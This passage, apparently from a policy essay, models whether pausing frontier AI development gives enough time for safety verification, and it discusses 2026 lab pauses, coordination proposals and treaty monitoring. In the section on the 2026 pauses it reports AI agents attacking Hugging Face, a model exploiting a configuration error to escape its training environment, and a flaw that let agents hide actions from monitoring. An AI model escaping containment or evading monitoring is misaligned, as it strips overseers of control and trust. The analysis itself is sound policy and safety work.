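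The model is more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know. Suppose the regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 5 per cent a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so research has to halve it nearly six times. This takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, and the whole period may last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the calculation assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

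One policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of that figure. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops capabilities along the original path, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 per cent, this leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 per cent. Customers lose all service for the 30 months, which is 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

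Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the share of capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer. A limit on the hazard works only if someone can measure the hazard. Gan assumes that outside assessors can, and so assumes that part of the verification problem is already solved.

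Gan's results favour an earlier pause than Bostrom's. In Gan's main scenario, a pause helps most if it begins at the start and does harm if it begins after about month 16, when the current system is already dangerous and little further danger lies ahead. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best starting date moves to month 9, but pausing then still leaves a risk of 27 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent left by pausing at the start. Bostrom's burst is much larger than this threefold improvement, with progress initially more than 20 times as fast as at a yearly rate of 5 per cent. Much of their disagreement about timing therefore depends on how much more researchers would learn from the real system, which nobody has measured.

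### Competition and the value of a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same setting to study why laboratories go so fast. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. Each bears only a third of the hazard its speed adds but gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of winning the prize.

In the main scenario, racing laboratories finish development in 18 months with a catastrophe risk of 75 per cent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 per cent. If one laboratory alone slowed to that pace, the others would slow down only partly and the risk would still be 57 per cent. If the racing risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent.

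The 18 months are again an input, because Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. The figure of 69 months is not an estimate of the best policy for society, because the joint payoff leaves out what customers lose. As a result, the rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power.

Together the two papers show that the risk depends heavily on how laboratories use the extra time. In both papers, development can take 30 months, a year longer than at full speed. If laboratories keep putting 5 per cent of their computing power into safety research, the risk is 47 per cent. If they first spend a year on safety research alone and then give it all the computing power that development doesn't need, the risk is about 2 per cent, assuming safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario. A rule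 that limits only speed would miss most of this reduction in risk.

### A year or two, or several decades

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a far better source of evidence. He wants to slow progress rather than halt training. He believes that if this gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

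Soares's toy model, by contrast, implies that a two-year delay could fall far short. If alignment takes 25 years of serial research time and the critical system is seven years away, that delay gives researchers only nine of the years they need. The delay would have to last 18 years for them to finish. Two years would make the difference only if the field was within two years of finishing when the system was originally due.

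This is one reason Soares and Yudkowsky have looked for ways to change who does the research. According to a January 2024 MIRI strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, both men think people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of cognitive ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A pause would then have to last long enough to develop that technology too. Carlsmith doubts that this would solve the problem, because human motives might not make people safe if they had the power to take over the world.

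The disagreement is partly about whether research can go much faster. Suppose again that AI becomes a useful researcher in year 1 of the worked example, at level 35, and makes verification research ten times as fast and capability research three times as fast. Developers build the critical system four months later, and researchers can verify it about seven months after that. A pause of that length just below the critical level would close the gap, whereas without AI help the pause would have to last eight years. Carlsmith likewise argues that time still matters when AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. But any research that AI cannot speed up would make the wait longer.

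Amodei is probably right that nobody in 2023 could have learned much about deceptive agents, because there were hardly any to study. But an earlier pause could still have been useful, because even without better models, people could have started looking for the right concepts, which Soares considers the slowest part of the work. Amodei gives no figure for how much an extra year would reduce the risk. He had earlier forecast that a dependable way of diagnosing very advanced models would arrive between 2030 and 2035. If critical systems would otherwise arrive in 2028, a two-year delay would move them only to 2030, the start of that range.

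A short slowdown is therefore a reasonable bet if research on current models is as productive as Amodei thinks, but it does not address the case where Soares is right.

### Stockpiled computing power

A pause might only postpone progress. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause, they could use them all when it ends and make a sudden jump in capability. People call this stockpile an overhang. Gan reports that Bostrom lists a computing overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and that the AI Futures Project has a similar concern about international agreements that end.

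An overhang would greatly change the worked example. Suppose that half the progress developers miss during a pause returns on the day it ends. After four years they would have stored up 30 units, so they would jump from 20 to 50 with the verification frontier at 20. After eight years they would jump to 80 with the frontier at 40. The pause would have to last ten years instead of eight for verification of the critical system to come first, and researchers still could not verify a system at 80 or above.

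One response is to keep limiting the speed of development after the pause. Extra computing power then becomes an advantage, because developers can follow the old development path with a smaller share of the total and use the rest for safety research. Without such a limit, Gan's formulas imply that a 12-month pause at the start would postpone the end of the period by only about five months.

Even that faster catch-up does not always increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, the 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers then spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, as people who worry about an overhang usually assume, the pause could raise the risk. The objection is therefore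 a stronger reason not to end a pause abruptly than not to begin one.

### Longer exposure to other dangers

Waiting for safer AI also means living longer with the risks from war, engineered pandemics and existing AI systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop a general version of this objection in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, the total risk depends on how long people spend at each level, and faster progress shortens that time. Going faster therefore makes survival more likely if the annual risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't reduce the chance of survival.

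The conclusion holds for a balanced change that speeds up all technologies together, but a slowdown in AI capabilities that lets safety research continue changes their relative speeds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve with calendar time, independently of the technology that speeds up, so faster progress can turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. The worked example is similar, since the verification frontier rises by 5 units a year whatever developers build. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that some risks, such as step hazard, come from the act of developing a technology, and changing the date of development may leave these unchanged.

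The objection still means that waiting helps only if the risk from AI falls by more than the other risks add. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. If a ten-year wait lowers the risk from AI from 20 to 5 per cent, the total risk falls from 20 to about 7 per cent. If the research achieves nothing, the total rises to about 22 per cent.

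Systems just short of AGI might make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping people make weapons. Bostrom tests this by doubling the death rate once AGI is available. If AGI is available now and the five-year stage brings progress of 5 per cent a year, the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years when it starts at 80 per cent.

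### Deaths that earlier AI might have prevented

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths as soon as it existed, the eight-year pause in the worked example would result in around 500 million preventable deaths. Amodei, who is asking for a slowdown, takes this harm seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

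Those figures are an upper limit, because a superintelligence could not save everyone on its first day. Bostrom expects medical breakthroughs from systems just short of AGI to take time to reduce death rates, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. A superintelligence might shorten those delays, but it would probably not remove them. A slowdown could also let doctors and drug companies keep using existing AI systems, which would preserve some of the medical progress that AI makes possible.

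We also have to compare these deaths with those that a failed launch would cause. A little over eight billion people are alive, so 62 million deaths are about three quarters of one per cent of them. If we count only existing people and treat every death alike, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year of research that reduces it by a tenth removes two percentage points, and the delay is worthwhile. If the research reduces it by only a hundredth, it removes a fifth of a percentage point, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

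## Whether a slowdown can be agreed and kept long enough

A slowdown gives researchers extra time only if developers accept it and keep to it. The deadline in premise 1 depends on what companies choose to train and what governments allow, so people could move it, but no single company or government controls it.

### When only one developer stops

Suppose the most capable system in the worked example belongs to one company, and its closest rival is six months behind. The leader would build the critical system in year 2. If the leader pauses for eight years, the rival builds that system after two and a half years, when the verification frontier is at 12.5 instead of 10. The eight-year pause therefore delays the critical system by only six months. If the two companies are level, the pause doesn't delay it at all.

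This may understate what a leader can achieve, because followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The six and 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81 per cent is the value that makes the model reproduce them.

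In this scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which lowers it to 27 per cent. But this result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. A joint two-year pause leaves a risk of 7 per cent if that assumption holds, but 79 per cent if both countries carry on to the end.

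Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but competition led it to drop the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news outlet Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is a reasonable view of what one company achieves by pausing alone, but if every company in a close race takes it, none of them will pause.

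### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work later that year. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the announcement.

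OpenAI paused more widely on 20 September. It had been training its frontier models in an offline copy of the web, and one of them exploited a configuration error to get out. According to the company's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of AI agents then attacked the research environments to find weaknesses, engineers fixed what the agents found, and frontier training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

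Outsiders have only partly checked the result. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not confirmed the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

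Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed pre-training, the first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and that Amodei attributed it to a higher safety standard rather than an incident. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

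The next table compares these pauses with longer proposed ones. It shows how far the verification frontier in the worked example would rise during each pause, at 5 units a year. In that example, the frontier is 40 units short when developers build the critical system.

| Pause or proposal | Length | Rise in the verification frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.2 |
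| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | 0.6 |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a US-China pause from 2035 | 5 years | 25 |
| Pause needed in the worked example | 8 years | 40 |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Potentially decades | 100 in two decades |

Counting the first three rows as pauses is generous, since each company stopped only part of its own work and no rule required its rivals to stop. They show that a company can interrupt expensive training when it finds a specific fault. OpenAI took 11 days to find and patch holes in a computer network, but nobody has a comparable list of repairs that would make a superintelligence verifiable.

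OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, has since proposed a more general condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This comes close to making premise 4 a rule for training as well as release. But the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new requirements were slowing releases, but the company still decides for itself when the evidence is good enough.

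### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Leike, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argued that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Sutskever added that people must build the tools before they are needed.

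Two months later Amodei proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
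3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance monitoring allows.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. This makes a promise to slow down easier to believe, but does not itself slow development. The second step would slow it, but companies that jointly restrict what they develop may break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. Former US treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin have suggested a presidential working group in which competitors could meet without that legal risk, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*.

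Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day Amodei's essay appeared. They have not agreed on a pace. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists his suggestions, which include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next.

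Suppose each generation of models takes four months to build without the wait, and the wait adds its full length to that. Capability growth in the worked example would fall from 15 units a year to between about 8.6 and 10. Verification comes first only if growth falls to 3 units a year or less, which would take a wait of about 16 months per generation. The proposed wait would therefore help a field already close to success, but it could not close a gap as wide as the one in the example.

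Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on a shared measure of general capability and promise not to pass a set level until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he concedes that better reasoning techniques can raise a model's ability without changing its score, and he has not named a first threshold. Still, a limit of this kind suits the problem better than a fixed number of days, because it would hold capabilities back for as long as verification took.

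### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It sets no limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Ya Libnan notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

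Trump has refused to slow development. At a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that people had to be careful with it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Chinese president Xi Jinping.

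The two governments are talking, however, and in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They have also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

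None of these agreements extends the deadline, though a warning channel could help governments respond to an accident, and regular talks might make a later treaty easier to negotiate. The Irish Times column predicts little action for now, but suggests that a disaster people survived might bring strict regulation quickly, as thalidomide did for medicines in Britain in the 1960s. Regulation prompted this way would come too late if humanity did not survive the first serious failure.

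### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. The Irish Times column lists other possible motives, including slowing a ruinously expensive race, forming a cartel or heading off stricter outside rules.

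These suspicions are reasonable, since a freeze protects whoever is ahead when it starts. But a rule can be necessary even if a company gains from it, and the column replies that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power despite similar temptations. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Safety advocates would object to exempting small models completely, because anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

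The companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record share offerings when they called for a slower pace. OpenAI postponed its offering while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, then announced its six-week delay 11 days later.

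A more serious objection is that a slowdown at home could let a rival abroad take the lead. Gan's model partly supports this objection. In the model, if the follower keeps racing, limiting the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader most near the end of development, when systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up with a dangerous programme.

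Other forms of restraint do better in the same model. If the leader gives 5 per cent of its computing power to capability research and 25 per cent to safety research throughout, the global risk falls to 41 per cent. If the leader also protected its methods well enough to halve the rate at which ideas spread to the follower, it could pause for 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. A country that is ahead can therefore show some restraint on its own, but a pause of several years needs its rivals to join.

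### Checking that a rival has stopped

Rivals will join a slowdown only if each can tell whether the others are complying. Monitoring compliance is probably easier than verifying that a superintelligence is safe, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what any AI system is trying to do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how governments could check compliance with such agreements. To verify a limit on large training runs, inspectors would locate the specialised chips that such runs need, rule out sites too small to matter, and then check what the remaining chips are doing. For the last step, a data centre could account for its chips' working hours. In a 30-day month, for example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of them were used, they still need to determine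 whether the other 200,000 would be enough for a forbidden run.

A determined state could split one training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still send text answers to users but could not exchange with other groups the much larger volumes of data that joint training requires. They also discuss tamper-proof processors that would sit beside each chip and record or restrict its work. One version might take less than two years to design and test.

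Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Whistleblowers and interviews would help too. But most of the other methods need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart warned in their November 2024 survey that some of this work has to start early because it involves long stretches of research that must be done in sequence. Twenty months later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* still considered the necessary tools missing. Research could close this gap in compliance monitoring, but tools that arrive after the critical system can't help to postpone it.

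Scher and Thiergart studied limits on the size of training runs partly because the science of AI safety is too immature for a treaty based on safety cases. Until researchers know how to verify that a superintelligence is safe, governments could monitor a simple halt but not an agreement that allowed only safe systems.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep over time. In Gan's main example, both countries stop capability research, so the follower stays six months behind, but both keep installing chips, which would make any secret programme faster. A follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

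Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats also gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. This is no better than complying once p reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

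As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent, so monitoring costs more. A country will pay at most what it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5. The cost passes this limit once a cheat could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
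|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors confirm it | 25.5 |

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the same model, an overtaken leader still finishes development first after it restarts, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating.

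In another respect, the example is too optimistic, because monitoring that is barely enough to deter a rational cheat would still miss 68 per cent of actual attempts. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted at most a 10 per cent chance of missing an attempt would need about six times as much monitoring from the first day, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

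On these numbers, an agreement could last the year or so that Amodei wants, but not the five years of Plan A or the eight that the worked example needs, mainly because computing power keeps growing. If the agreement also capped each country's stock of chips, the time a cheat needed to catch up would no longer shrink, and the pause could last much longer. Inspectors already counting chips could check the cap, but it would restrict ordinary AI services and safety research as well as the development of stronger models.
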